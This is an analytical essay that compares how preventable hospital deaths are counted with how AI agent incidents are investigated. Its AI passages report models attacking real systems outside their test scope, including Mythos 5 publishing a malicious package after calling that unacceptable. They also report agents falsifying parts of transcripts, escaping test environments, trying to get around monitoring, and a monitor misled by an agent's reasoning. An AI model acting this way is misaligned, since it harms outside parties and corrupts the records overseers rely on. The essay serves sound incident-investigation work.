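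A reviewer can follow a mistake much more closely in a transcript than in most medical charts. In the Mythos 5 run of nearly 1,900 actions, Anthropic could see that the model reached the real internet at about action 30, settled on the malicious package by about action 70, and published it around action 1,400. It spent most of the time in between trying to open a PyPI account, which required an email address. A computer can search millions of such records. Researchers can also replay a run from any point to see what else the model might have done, which they can't do with a patient.

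At action 81, the model wrote in its reasoning that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page looked like the real internet. At the next action, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. Hospital charts seldom include a comparable record of a doctor thinking of the right diagnosis and dismissing it.

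In its first report, in July, Anthropic largely accepted this reasoning and wrote that Claude had believed the systems it attacked were part of the simulation. In September the company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said. One reason was an experiment in which Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the output of each tool the model had used, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

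The experiment is suggestive, but the copies had not read the instructions saying that there was no internet access, and those instructions would make anyone more likely to think they were in a simulation. The experiment shows that the model could recognise the evidence when shown it alone, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning in the transcript was sincere. People still disagree about how much of the blame for what happened belongs to the model rather than the faulty test.

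Clinicians' notes can mislead in the same way. A doctor who has settled on the wrong diagnosis tends to write down the symptoms that fit it, and a reviewer who has only the notes may find the treatment reasonable. The best protection is to check evidence the doctor didn't write, such as laboratory results. For an agent, the equivalents are the commands it ran and the records of the systems it accessed. A reviewer that relies on the agent's reasoning instead can be misled, as one automated monitor was by the Mythos 5 model's reasoning in Anthropic's tests.

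Records of actions are not perfectly reliable either. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. Most of the transcripts were also missing some of the agent's activity, partly because the system reset itself during the run.

### What investigators need developers to keep

A search can find an incident but may not explain why it happened. Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for tracing an incident back through three kinds of cause, based on methods that accident investigators use in fields such as aviation.

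System factors are features of the agent that stay the same across tasks, such as its training and the scaffold around the model. Contextual factors are specific to a task, and include the user's instructions, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors occur when the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, makes a poor decision or carries out an action badly. Ezell and colleagues use the term only to describe behaviour, and do not assume that agents think as people do.

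The January incident has causes of all three kinds, and each would show up in a different record.

| Kind of cause | In the January incident | Where an investigator would look |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | The test software did not let the model end the task | Logs of the scaffold |
| **Contextual** | The internet connection was open, and the instructions did not say which systems the model could attack | The full instructions, and the state of the network during the run |
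| **Cognitive** | The model took an outsider's machine for part of the exercise | The model's reasoning and actions |

An investigator with only the model's output would see the last of these clearly but might have to guess at the others. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to log the inputs and outputs of every component, with times and exact version numbers. Developers should also record what the tools allowed the agent to do and any errors the tools returned. Much of this is private or commercially sensitive, so the framework separates what belongs in an incident report from what a developer should keep and show to investigators on request. For example, a report might contain an edited log while the developer keeps the complete one.

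Investigators may also need to rerun the agent under the same conditions, which requires the same version of the model. Wijk and colleagues could not do this for the Hugging Face attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and OpenAI told them the model was no longer available even to its own researchers.

Time limits on storage are another obstacle. The January transcript was about seven months old when Anthropic found it. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept the inputs and outputs of its models for 30 days by default and stored nothing for some approved customers. If the same rules still apply, a search of customers' transcripts like Anthropic's search of its tests could usually go back only about a month. Longer storage would help investigators but would also expose more of what users had typed. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping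 logs longer where accidents are more likely or more serious, for instance when an agent can spend a user's money.

### What a random sample would add

Wijk and colleagues tested whether their records were complete by comparing them with OpenAI's copy of the message board that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had used to communicate. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in their transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Allowing for gaps within individual transcripts, they had a little over 90% of it. A similar check might have exposed the missing batch in July, if someone had taken a random sample of test runs from another source, such as the testing partner's network logs, and looked for each one in Anthropic's collection.

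It also matters who chooses the records. OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They later received 1,196 that matched a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and substantially revised and expanded their report as they got more data. Transcripts selected for signs of a break-in can't show how many agents saw the same opportunity and didn't take it.

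A random sample of transcripts would be nearly useless for finding another incident like these four, but it could measure common, minor errors, which a search for disasters ignores. In samples of Anthropic's training records, an automated classifier flagged 2% to 3% of attempts for a mild form of the same fault, in which a model recognises a rule and then argues its way around it. A random sample of 1,000 such attempts would contain about 20 to 30 cases. Two people could read and judge each case separately to see how often they agreed. Doing the same with customers' transcripts would produce a rate with a known denominator, which none of Anthropic's three searches did.

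Outsiders would need considerable access to do this. In July, METR set out what independent investigators should ask after an incident and what they might need. According to The Decoder, this includes complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred.

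It is unclear how much of the evidence the public will see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which addressed a different question, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts, but readers could not check most of the reasoning.

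## To Err Is Human and the figure of 98,000 deaths

The Harvard team published its results in 1991, but most of the public never heard of them. In November 1999 the Institute of Medicine announced in *To Err Is Human* that medical errors kill at least 44,000, and perhaps as many as 98,000, Americans in hospital every year. Even the lower figure exceeded the number of deaths from car accidents (43,458), breast cancer (42,297) or AIDS (16,516). The Institute had collected no new data. It applied rates from the Harvard study and the study in Utah and Colorado to every hospital admission in the country. The report listed its sources but did not show the calculation.

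### Rebuilding the estimate

Anyone can try the calculation with the rates in the committee's own chapter:

preventable deaths = admissions × share with an adverse event × share of those events that were fatal × share that were preventable

| | New York, 1984 | Utah and Colorado, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital admissions in 1997 | 33.6 million | 33.6 million |
| Share with an adverse event | 3.7% | 2.9% |
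| Share of adverse events that were fatal | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| **Deaths from adverse events** | about 169,100 | about 64,300 |
| Share of adverse events that were preventable | 58% | 53% |
| **Preventable deaths** | about 98,100 | about 34,100 |
| **Figure the committee published** | 98,000 | 44,000 |

The New York column matches the published figure, but the other column gives about 10,000 fewer deaths than the published 44,000. To reach 44,000 out of 64,300, about 68% of the deaths would have to be preventable, rather than 53%.

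The committee may have used a separate preventable share for deaths. Skeptical Scalpel (2016), a surgeon's blog, mentions reanalyses of the two studies that put the preventable share of deaths from adverse events at 54% to 69.6%. Taking 69.6% of 64,300 gives about 44,800, close to the published figure. The 54% could then be New York's share. Leape (2001), in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, wrote of 180,000 deaths from medical accidents, 98,000 of them preventable, which is also 54%. This is guesswork, but if the committee did use separate shares, the New York column above reaches 98,000 partly by coincidence, because its lower number of deaths is offset by a higher preventable share.

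The inputs also have problems. The committee's opening summary swaps the two studies' adverse event rates, though the text later gets them right. The report gives the preventable share of New York's adverse events as 58% in one place and 70% in another, while *Preventing medical injury* (Leape, Lawthers and Brennan, 1993) found that two-thirds were preventable. The 58% is also a share of all injuries, most of which healed within a month, so the share for deaths may be different. A 58% share for deaths is at least possible, since the reviewers thought negligence was involved in 51.3% of the deaths, and errors are more common than negligence.

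Here is what happens to the New York estimate when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | New value | Preventable deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No change | | 98,100 |
| Share with an adverse event | 3.2% (lower end of the confidence interval) | 84,800 |
| Share with an adverse event | 4.2% (upper end) | 111,300 |
| Share preventable | 54% | 91,300 |
| Share preventable | 70% | 118,400 |
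| Share fatal | 6.6% (from Utah and Colorado) | 47,600 |

Of the inputs to the estimate, the share of injuries that were fatal matters most and rests on the fewest cases. Reviewers in Utah and Colorado found 459 adverse events, of which 6.6%, or about 30, were fatal. Each of those deaths represents roughly 2,000 deaths in the national total.

The committee treated the two studies as the ends of a range. But one study covered 1984 and the other 1992, so the results could equally mean that preventable deaths had fallen by 55%. Brennan, who worked on both studies, thought the committee's figures were inflated and, according to AHRQ, argued that the same data could show hospitals becoming safer. That reading is also shaky, because the studies covered different states and their reviewers had different training.

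### Could the patients have lived?

Harold Sox and Steven Woloshin, two doctors at Dartmouth, checked the committee's sources and could not confirm the number of deaths. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000) accepted the adverse event rates. It found weaker support for the claim that about half the events were preventable, because the original studies had not defined a preventable event or formally tested whether judgements of preventability were reliable. It found the least support for the number of preventable deaths. Sox told Relias Media, in *Doubt cast on numbers quoted in IOM report*, that the researchers had used excellent methods to count injuries but that their judgements about deaths "seemed more like educated guesses".

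Sox and Woloshin also objected that the reanalyses had relied on summaries of the cases instead of the full records. Skeptical Scalpel gives an example from one of the papers behind the estimate. A 39-year-old woman had her gallbladder removed and came back three days later with fever and pain. Bile was leaking into her abdomen, and she spent four days in hospital under observation. The reviewers called this preventable, but the summary doesn't give the source of the leak. It might have been preventable if a clip had slipped off the main duct, but bile can also leak from a tiny duct that the surgeon could not have seen.

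People who had worked on the estimate disagreed about what the reviewers had judged. Brennan wrote that the doctors in both studies did not judge whether errors had caused the injuries. Richardson, Bisgard and Berwick (2000) replied that the New York team had asked its reviewers whether a reasonably avoidable error could have caused each injury. That question was on the form, but "could have caused" is a weaker test than "caused", and the committee's announcement used the stronger wording.

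McDonald, Weiner and Hui raised a different objection. They called the committee's report "hot and shrill" in an article that Relias Media's *Journal Reviews* quotes, and complained that the original studies had no control group. Very sick patients often die even when nobody makes a mistake, so some of those who died after an error would have died anyway. Estimating how many requires the death rate among similar patients who had no adverse event. McDonald and colleagues used the death rate among all the New York patients whose records the screeners had flagged.

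Leape (2000), in *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated*, showed that this comparison does not work. The screeners flagged records for signs that something had gone wrong, not for how ill the patient was, and one of the 18 signs was death. If death had been the only sign, everyone in the comparison group would have died, and patients with adverse events could not have had a higher death rate. The group also left out many very sick patients whose treatment had gone smoothly.

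This answers the calculation but not the objection. Leape conceded that nobody could calculate excess deaths from the New York data, and that hindsight bias (the tendency to think an outcome was foreseeable once it is known) may have inflated the count. He went back to the deaths that reviewers had called negligent. In 14% of them, the patient was severely ill and the injury tipped the balance. In the other 86%, he judged the error a major factor, as when doctors left a blocked intestine untreated for more than a day until it ruptured. These judgements were unpublished, and Leape had both worked on the study and sat on the committee. He also wrote that the study had excluded terminally ill patients, which is hard to reconcile with the comatose patient with lung cancer whom Brennan and colleagues had described.

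Leape thought the total was, if anything, too low. Besides the known gaps in the New York records, he pointed out that neither study had looked at surgery outside hospitals, where more than half of operations took place. Studies that searched more closely also found more harm. In one, reviewers thought that 14% to 27% of deaths from heart attack, pneumonia and stroke were preventable. These are good reasons to think that the two original studies missed injuries, but weaker reasons to think that the death toll was too low, because many of the injuries that only a closer search finds are likely to be minor. The study of heart attack, pneumonia and stroke did look at deaths, but it covered only 182.

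Leape also argued that it is unethical to discount a death because the patient was dying. He is surely right when the aim is prevention, since the same mistake could kill a healthier patient next time. But the committee had compared its total with deaths from car accidents, a comparison the New York researchers had warned against because some of their patients had not had long to live. When other researchers asked doctors reviewing deaths in Veterans Affairs hospitals how long the patients would otherwise have lived, the number of deaths that seemed to matter fell sharply.

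The estimate also depends on the rules for combining reviewers' opinions. California Healthline's *New Study Questions Results of 1999 Institute of Medicine Report* describes work by Thomas and colleagues, who varied the number of reviewers and how confident they had to be. Depending on the rules, the national total could be from 50% lower to 30% higher than the committee's. For the upper figure of 98,000 deaths, that range is about 49,000 to 127,000.

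### Up to 250,000 and down to 22,000

Later estimates were higher. *A new, evidence-based estimate of patient harms associated with hospital care* (2013) gave a lower limit of 210,000 deaths a year. *Medical error* (Makary and Daniel, 2016) estimated 251,454, which would make medical error the third leading cause of death in the United States.

*Estimating deaths due to medical error* (Shojania and Dixon-Woods, 2016) points out that Makary and Daniel's analysis, which newspapers widely called a study, contained no new data. Makary and Daniel averaged four earlier estimates, three of which came from studies that found 14, 12 and 9 deaths. The 2013 estimate used mostly the same studies, so its agreement with theirs is not independent evidence.

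The study with 14 deaths shows how such small counts become such large estimates. Its reviewers read the records of 2,341 admissions in North Carolina, so the 14 deaths that an adverse event had caused or contributed to were 0.6% of the sample. Applying that rate to the 33.6 million admissions of 1997 gives about 200,000 deaths. Each death in the sample adds more than 14,000 to the total, so if the reviewers were wrong about one patient, the total is wrong by that much.

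The reviewers could easily have been wrong, because these studies set out to count injuries and had no stated method for deciding whether an injury had killed the patient. Shojania and Dixon-Woods imagine a patient in intensive care whose organs are failing from an infection. The staff give the patient an antibiotic that causes an allergic rash. A week after they change the drug, the patient dies of organ failure. The rash was a preventable adverse event, but it probably did not cause the death.

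One of the small studies looked only at patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older and some disabled Americans. Applying its death rate to all admissions means applying it to childbirth, the most common reason for going into hospital. HealthGrades, a company that sells hospital ratings, produced the fourth estimate by adding up the deaths associated with conditions such as pressure ulcers and infections, which are most common in patients who are already likely to die. Its total of 389,576 was more than half of all deaths in American hospitals.

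A simple comparison with all hospital deaths would have shown that several of these claims were implausible. About 700,000 people die in American hospitals each year, so 251,454 preventable deaths would be more than a third of them. At a U.S. Senate hearing nearly 15 years after the Institute of Medicine's report, a speaker said that preventable deaths in hospitals could exceed 1,000 a day, which would be more than half of all hospital deaths.

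Other researchers started with patients who had died in hospital and asked doctors whether better care would have prevented the deaths. Benjamin Rodwin and colleagues at Yale combined eight such studies from Canada and Europe, covering 12,503 deaths, in a 2020 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results). They found that 3.1% of the deaths were preventable, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2% to 4.1%. In the United States that would be about 22,165 deaths a year, including about 7,150 patients who could otherwise have expected to live more than three months. Rodwin told Medical Xpress (2020) that comparisons with a daily jumbo jet crash were "clearly exaggerated".

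Starting from deaths is the better way to count preventable deaths, because reviewers judge directly whether each death was preventable and see many more deaths. But they still depend on charts, which may not show a missed diagnosis, and most hospitals do few of the autopsies that would reveal one. Shojania has estimated that about 5% of deaths in American hospitals involve a missed diagnosis that might have changed the outcome. That would be 35,000 patients, though many would have died even with the right diagnosis. The true number of preventable deaths in the United States is probably in the tens of thousands, and nobody has shown that it is near 250,000.

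### What followed the announcement

Congress began hearings within two weeks of the report's release, and President Clinton ordered a government-wide review of its recommendations. Newspapers put the death toll in their headlines. From 2001 Congress provided $50 million a year for research on patient safety. *Five Years After To Err Is Human* (Leape and Berwick, 2005) credits this funding with bringing hundreds of new investigators into the field. The amount was small compared with the National Institutes of Health's $28 billion budget, and in 2004 the government redirected nearly all of it to studies of information technology.

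Many hospitals also took concentrated potassium chloride, which can stop the heart, off ward shelves. From 2003, the main body that accredits American hospitals required them to adopt 11 safety practices, such as better checks of patients' identities.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals and doctors report errors in confidence to specialised safety organisations, and protects those reports from use in lawsuits. The committee had asked for such legal protection, but it had also wanted a mandatory national system for reporting deaths and serious injuries, which Congress did not create. Leape and Berwick complained in 2005 that the country still had no comprehensive system for monitoring patient safety. The United States therefore had no regular way to find out whether the number of deaths from medical error was falling.

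The best argument for announcing a shocking total is that the New York results had been available for eight years without producing anything like this response. But the committee also had the Institute's prestige and a careful publicity plan, so the number was not the only reason for the response.

Leape himself wrote in 2001 that the number had "drowned out" the report's main message, that injuries come from faulty systems and not from faulty doctors and nurses. Many doctors took the total as an accusation and argued about the arithmetic. Much of the public went on thinking that the answer was to get rid of bad doctors, as it had before the report. In a 1997 poll that the committee cites, 75% of respondents said that keeping professionals with bad track records from treating patients would be very effective.

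Shojania and Dixon-Woods worry more about how inflated totals affect the field. Clinicians who hear that they cause a third of hospital deaths will not believe it, and may stop listening to the people who say so. A focus on deaths also draws attention away from painful but rarely fatal harm, such as pressure ulcers. If one estimate is 98,000 deaths and the next is 250,000, people may conclude that years of safety work made hospitals more dangerous, when the researchers had only changed their method.

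Sox, who did as much as anyone to undermine the number, still agreed with the committee about systems. "Whether the correct number is 44,000 or 4,400, it's too high," he said. A lower estimate with a published calculation would probably have drawn much of the same attention, and would have given doctors less to argue about.

### Tens of thousands of AI incidents

A similarly startling figure for AI appeared in September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic". The steps included escaping from test environments, hijacking websites and trying to get around monitoring.

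The number came from unnamed sources, and the article doesn't explain who counted or how. The Institute of Medicine named the studies it used, so Sox and Woloshin could check them, but nobody outside the companies can check this number.

The total also combines failed attempts with successful ones, and some of the incidents came from tests in which the companies were deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies. In medical terms, most were errors or near misses, and an unknown number were adverse events. Mills reports that the incidents vary in severity, but not how many were serious. Anthropic's own search, which counted only serious break-ins, had found four.

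There is also no usable denominator. Mills's sources say that Anthropic and other companies each conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If there were 30,000 incidents in 300,000 runs, the rate would be 10%, but it would be about one in 16,000 if there were as many runs as Anthropic has transcripts. The total also includes incidents outside testing, for which the article gives no exposure figure.

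The article gives one proper rate, from Anthropic's published tests of Claude Opus 5.5. The model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, in experiments where it could not complete the task any other way. Because the conditions are stated, readers can see that the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. If the companies' total grows, as the sources expect, readers won't be able to tell whether the models are getting worse or the companies are running more tests and searching their records more thoroughly.

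## The Veterans Affairs death reviews: judging whether harm was preventable

Every estimate of preventable deaths depends on doctors who read a record and judge whether the patient could have lived. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* had criticized the studies behind the figure of 98,000 deaths for never formally testing how reliable those judgments were. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer, researchers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, published such a test in 2001. They had more than one doctor read many of the records, and also asked the doctors how long the patients would have lived with the best possible care.

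### From 22.7% to 0.5%

The deaths occurred at seven VA hospitals in 1995 and 1996. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) reanalyses the reviews and describes how they were done. The original researchers started with 179 deaths and excluded 66 because the patients had come in for comfort care or had advanced cancer, and two more because of coding mistakes. After a day's training, thirteen practising hospital doctors read the remaining 111 records, using a form that led them through each part of the chart. They rated whether better care would have prevented the death, from "definitely yes" to "definitely not", and then estimated the likelihood as a percentage.

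The doctors gave 383 ratings, of which 2 were "definitely yes", 31 "probably yes" and 65 "uncertain". Hayward and Hofer used these ratings to estimate that 22.7% of all the deaths were at least possibly preventable and 6.0% probably or definitely preventable, according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*. These shares were similar to those in earlier studies. But when the researchers corrected for disagreement between reviewers and counted only patients who would have lived three months or more in good cognitive health, the share fell to 0.5%.

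Half a percent of 111 people is about half a person, so the last figure is a statistical estimate, not a count of patients. Newspapers nevertheless used the study to replace the estimate of 98,000 deaths with one of 5,000 to 15,000. Hayward was more cautious, saying in *Patient safety alert* that the study "generally supports the notion that there is a big problem".

Leape pointed out that 6.0% of 111 is only seven patients, so the 0.5% rested on opinions about how long seven people would have lived. The patients were elderly veterans at hospitals that happened to be taking part, and most records had only one or two reviews. Leape also suspected that doctors who had heard the New York figures wanted to show that things were not so bad.

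The small numbers are the most serious of these problems. The choice of patients probably made preventable deaths look more common, because the researchers excluded many dying patients and included extra deaths among patients whose laboratory results suggested a complication or a harmful drug level. The public argument about the death toll probably didn't influence the doctors, since they did the reviews in the late 1990s and the argument began only at the end of 1999.

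Leape also noticed that the VA's 6.0% was close to the 8% of deaths that the New York reviewers had found preventable. The two studies had similar estimates of how often better care would have let a patient leave hospital alive. The large gap between the headline figures came from correcting for disagreement among reviewers and leaving out patients who would have died soon anyway.

### How much of the agreement is luck

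Suppose two doctors each read the same 100 records of patients who died, and each calls 10 of the deaths preventable.

| | Second doctor: preventable | Second doctor: not preventable |
|---|---|---|
| **First doctor: preventable** | 4 | 6 |
| **First doctor: not preventable** | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 88 of the 100 deaths, which sounds good. But two doctors who picked 10 records each at random would agree on most of them as well. The chance that both would call a given death preventable is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance that neither would is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they would agree on 82% of the deaths without reading anything. Kappa, the usual measure of reviewer agreement, removes this luck:

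kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The doctors beat chance by 6 percentage points out of a possible 18. If each had called half of the deaths preventable and they had still agreed on 88%, chance agreement would have been only 50% and kappa would have been 0.76.

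Real reviews can look much worse than this. In *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients*, two readings of the same records gave the same answer 90% of the time on whether a record showed an injury from hospital care, but kappa was only 0.12. Eight records were judged to show such an injury in the first reading and four in the second, and the published figures imply that only one record was counted both times.

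For the VA reviews, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues used a related measure, the reliability of a single review, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the patients' cases. It was 0.23, or 23%. Another 17% came from some doctors being generally harsher than others, and the remaining 60% from doctors reacting differently to particular cases or being inconsistent.

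Such disagreement among reviewers is common. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) gathered 23 studies and found kappas from 0.10 to 0.50 for whether a death was preventable, compared with 0.21 to 0.76 for adverse events. A reviewer has to work out what happened to recognise an injury, but to call a death preventable they also have to imagine what would have happened with different care.

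### Why disagreement inflates the count

Reviewers' mistakes roughly canceled out in the Harvard team's two counts of adverse events. But when the thing being counted is rare, mistakes tend to raise the total, because reviewers have far more chances to wrongly say yes than to wrongly say no.

Suppose only 2 of 100 deaths were preventable. Each reviewer has a 75% chance of recognising each of those two, and a 5% chance of wrongly calling each of the other 98 preventable. The average number of deaths counted as preventable depends on the rule for counting.

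| Rule | From the 2 preventable deaths | From the other 98 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 1.5 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| Any one of three reviewers says yes | about 2 | about 14 | about 16 |
| At least two of three say yes | 1.7 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

A single careful reviewer counts three times as many preventable deaths as there really are. With three reviewers, counting every death that at least one of them judges preventable makes the total eight times the true number, and for most of those deaths the other two reviewers said no.

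Something like this seems to have happened in the VA data. About 9% of the individual ratings were "probably yes" or "definitely yes". But when Manaseki-Holland and colleagues removed the noise to estimate how an average reviewer would rate each death, fewer than 1% of deaths were more likely than not to be preventable.

In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) had four doctors rate how preventable each of 480 deaths at an Ottawa hospital was, on a scale of 0 to 100. Four-fifths of the 1,920 ratings were zero. A statistical model that grouped the deaths by their patterns of ratings put 31 of them in a group the researchers called "possibly preventable", but even in that group a typical rating had only about a one in four chance of being above 50. At least half the reviewers thought the patient would have been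 alive three months later in only 5 of the 31 cases. The VA reviews found a similarly steep drop in a smaller set of deaths.

Both corrections assume the typical opinion is right, but the one reviewer in four who says yes may have noticed a blood result the others missed. Correcting for disagreement shows what doctors as a group think about these deaths, and they could all be wrong.

Manaseki-Holland and colleagues doubt that the ratings can be used to estimate how many deaths were preventable. The VA doctors' ratings averaged 12.4%. If those percentages were real probabilities, adding them up would mean that better care would have saved about 12 of every 100 patients, even though hardly any individual death was more likely than not to be preventable. But nobody has shown that a death rated 20% is twice as preventable as one rated 10%. The researchers think the ratings can at most rank cases,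 and would rather ask reviewers how good the care was. That would not give a total, but with enough reviews it could show whether one hospital was doing worse than another.

### Knowing how it ended

Adding reviewers cannot correct a mistake that they all share, and all reviewers of a death know that the patient died. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of knowing the outcome in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975 and reprinted in a medical journal in 2003. Students in Israel read a short account of a little-known event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group saw four possible outcomes and estimated how likely each had been. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred, but each group was given a different outcome, so the sentence was false for three of them.

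| Outcome of the war | Average estimate by students who did not know the outcome | Average estimate by students who read that this had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across several events, and the estimate rose in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also affected which facts the students thought mattered. Those who read that the British had won gave particular weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after severe setbacks, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won thought it rather unimportant. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they largely failed.

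FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the work and one that succeeded. The successful attempt repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderately large effect.

Some change of opinion is reasonable, as Fischhoff acknowledged, because an outcome is evidence. A patient's death suggests that the patient was sicker than the chart implied. But it does not show that the doctor should have known this at the time, which is what a judgement about the quality of care should assess.

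*Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) tested whether the severity of an injury affects how doctors judge the care that led to it. The study took 21 real cases in which a patient was harmed under anaesthesia and added a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When 112 practising anaesthetists judged the care, the share of ratings of "appropriate" fell by about 30 percentage points if a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by nearly as much if a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

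The bias that Caplan and colleagues found is large enough to explain the whole 29-point gap between the Harvard reviewers' negligence rates for deaths and for quickly healed injuries. It may explain less than that, since anaesthetists reading short summaries may be easier to sway than doctors with a full chart, but the gap is still poor evidence that negligent care causes worse injuries.

### The English reviews

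*Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015) reports a much larger review than the VA's. Sixty-seven experienced doctors read the records of 100 randomly chosen deaths from each of 34 English hospital trusts, which run public hospitals. The doctors had training, written guidance and a structured form, and they discussed with an expert every death that seemed at all avoidable. A death counted as avoidable if the reviewer thought there was more than a 50% chance that it could have been avoided.

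| | Deaths reviewed | Avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1,000 | 5.2% |
| 2012/13 | 2,400 | 3.0% |
| Both periods | 3,400 | 3.6% |

Reviewers thought only 4 of the 3,400 deaths were definitely avoidable. Of the 123 deaths counted as avoidable, 74 were in the grade just above the 50% cutoff. Another 101 were in the grade just below it, so lowering the cutoff by one grade would have raised the total to 224.

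Hogan and colleagues give several possible reasons, besides better care in English hospitals, for the fall from 5.2% to 3.0%. The records from 2012/13 listed more serious illnesses, such as heart failure, which makes a death look harder to avoid. Orders not to resuscitate had become easier to see in the files. The researchers had reworded the question about avoidability, and doctors may have become more reluctant to criticise each other. The share of deaths with even slight evidence of avoidability fell much less, from 11.3% to 9.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. That pattern would fit reviewers having become less willing to judge a death "probably" avoidable.

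### What makes the judgements better

Adding reviewers works, and a standard formula shows how well. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.25, roughly the figure for the VA, averaging two reviews gives a reliability of 0.40, four gives 0.57 and twelve gives 0.80. A hospital that wanted to discipline someone over a particular death would need to be surer than that. For a kappa of 0.35, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues recommend 8 to 17 reviews of the same case, which gives a reliability of about 0.8 to 0.9. Most hospitals could not afford that many reviews of every death. An overall rate is easier to estimate, because it can be averaged over cases as well as reviewers, but it still needs a correction for the inflation described above.

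Structured forms and training seem to help less. Two of Hogan's reviewers had both and reached a kappa of 0.45 on 486 deaths, which is towards the top of the range in other studies but only moderate. The VA doctors also had both, and their reliability was 0.23.

Hiding the outcome from reviewers should remove the bias that the anaesthetists showed, but none of the three death reviews tried it. Hiding the outcome is hard when every record belongs to a patient who died. Researchers would have to mix in survivors' records and cut every record off before the outcome. Even then, reviewers could often tell from the hospital chart how the patient was doing.

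### Running the case again

A doctor who calls a death preventable is guessing what would have happened if the patient had received different care. With an AI agent, investigators can come much closer to seeing the alternative. For three of its four incidents, Anthropic cut the transcript off at a chosen action, changed something in it and let the same model continue from there. Researchers can repeat this many times, with and without the change, and measure how often the model goes on to take the harmful action. An AI grader classifies the results. For reruns of more than one step, another Claude model makes up the responses of the websites and machines the agent tries to use.

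| Model | Change to the transcript | What Anthropic measured | Without the change | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet was real | Acted outside the test environment | about 45% | about 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope, just before the next step | Stopped | 0% | 90% |
| Internal research model | The real company's name replaced with a fictitious one | Stopped within ten steps | 5.5% | 0% |
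| Internal research model | A thought, written into its reasoning, that the target was real | Stopped within ten steps | 5.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A domain record showing a business several years old | Acted against the company's site | about 69% | about 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access was not permitted | Acted against the company's site | about 69% | about 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Acted against the company's site | about 69% | 0% |

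The three models responded to different things. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real and assumed it had permission, so evidence about permission affected its behavior but further proof that the company existed did not. In reruns from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package, signs that the internet was real raised the share in which it said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those reruns it then looked for a simulated way to upload it.

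The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. A reviewer with only the original transcript might reasonably give it credit for that, but in reruns from the same moment it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten steps gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would still have been attacking after 100 steps in about 57% of cases. If the same cause kept it going each time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either way, the good outcome was mostly luck, so judging the model by it would be the anaesthetists' mistake in reverse.

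Some reruns test a fix to the model's setup. Anthropic told the internal model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had broken. Restarted from the point where its target had gone offline, the model gave up within four steps every time. This is unusually direct evidence, and it suggests that simply allowing the model to stop would have prevented this incident.

### Where the reruns can mislead

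A rerun is a simulation, and its edits and made-up responses may look unrealistic. A model that detects this may behave differently than it would on the real internet.

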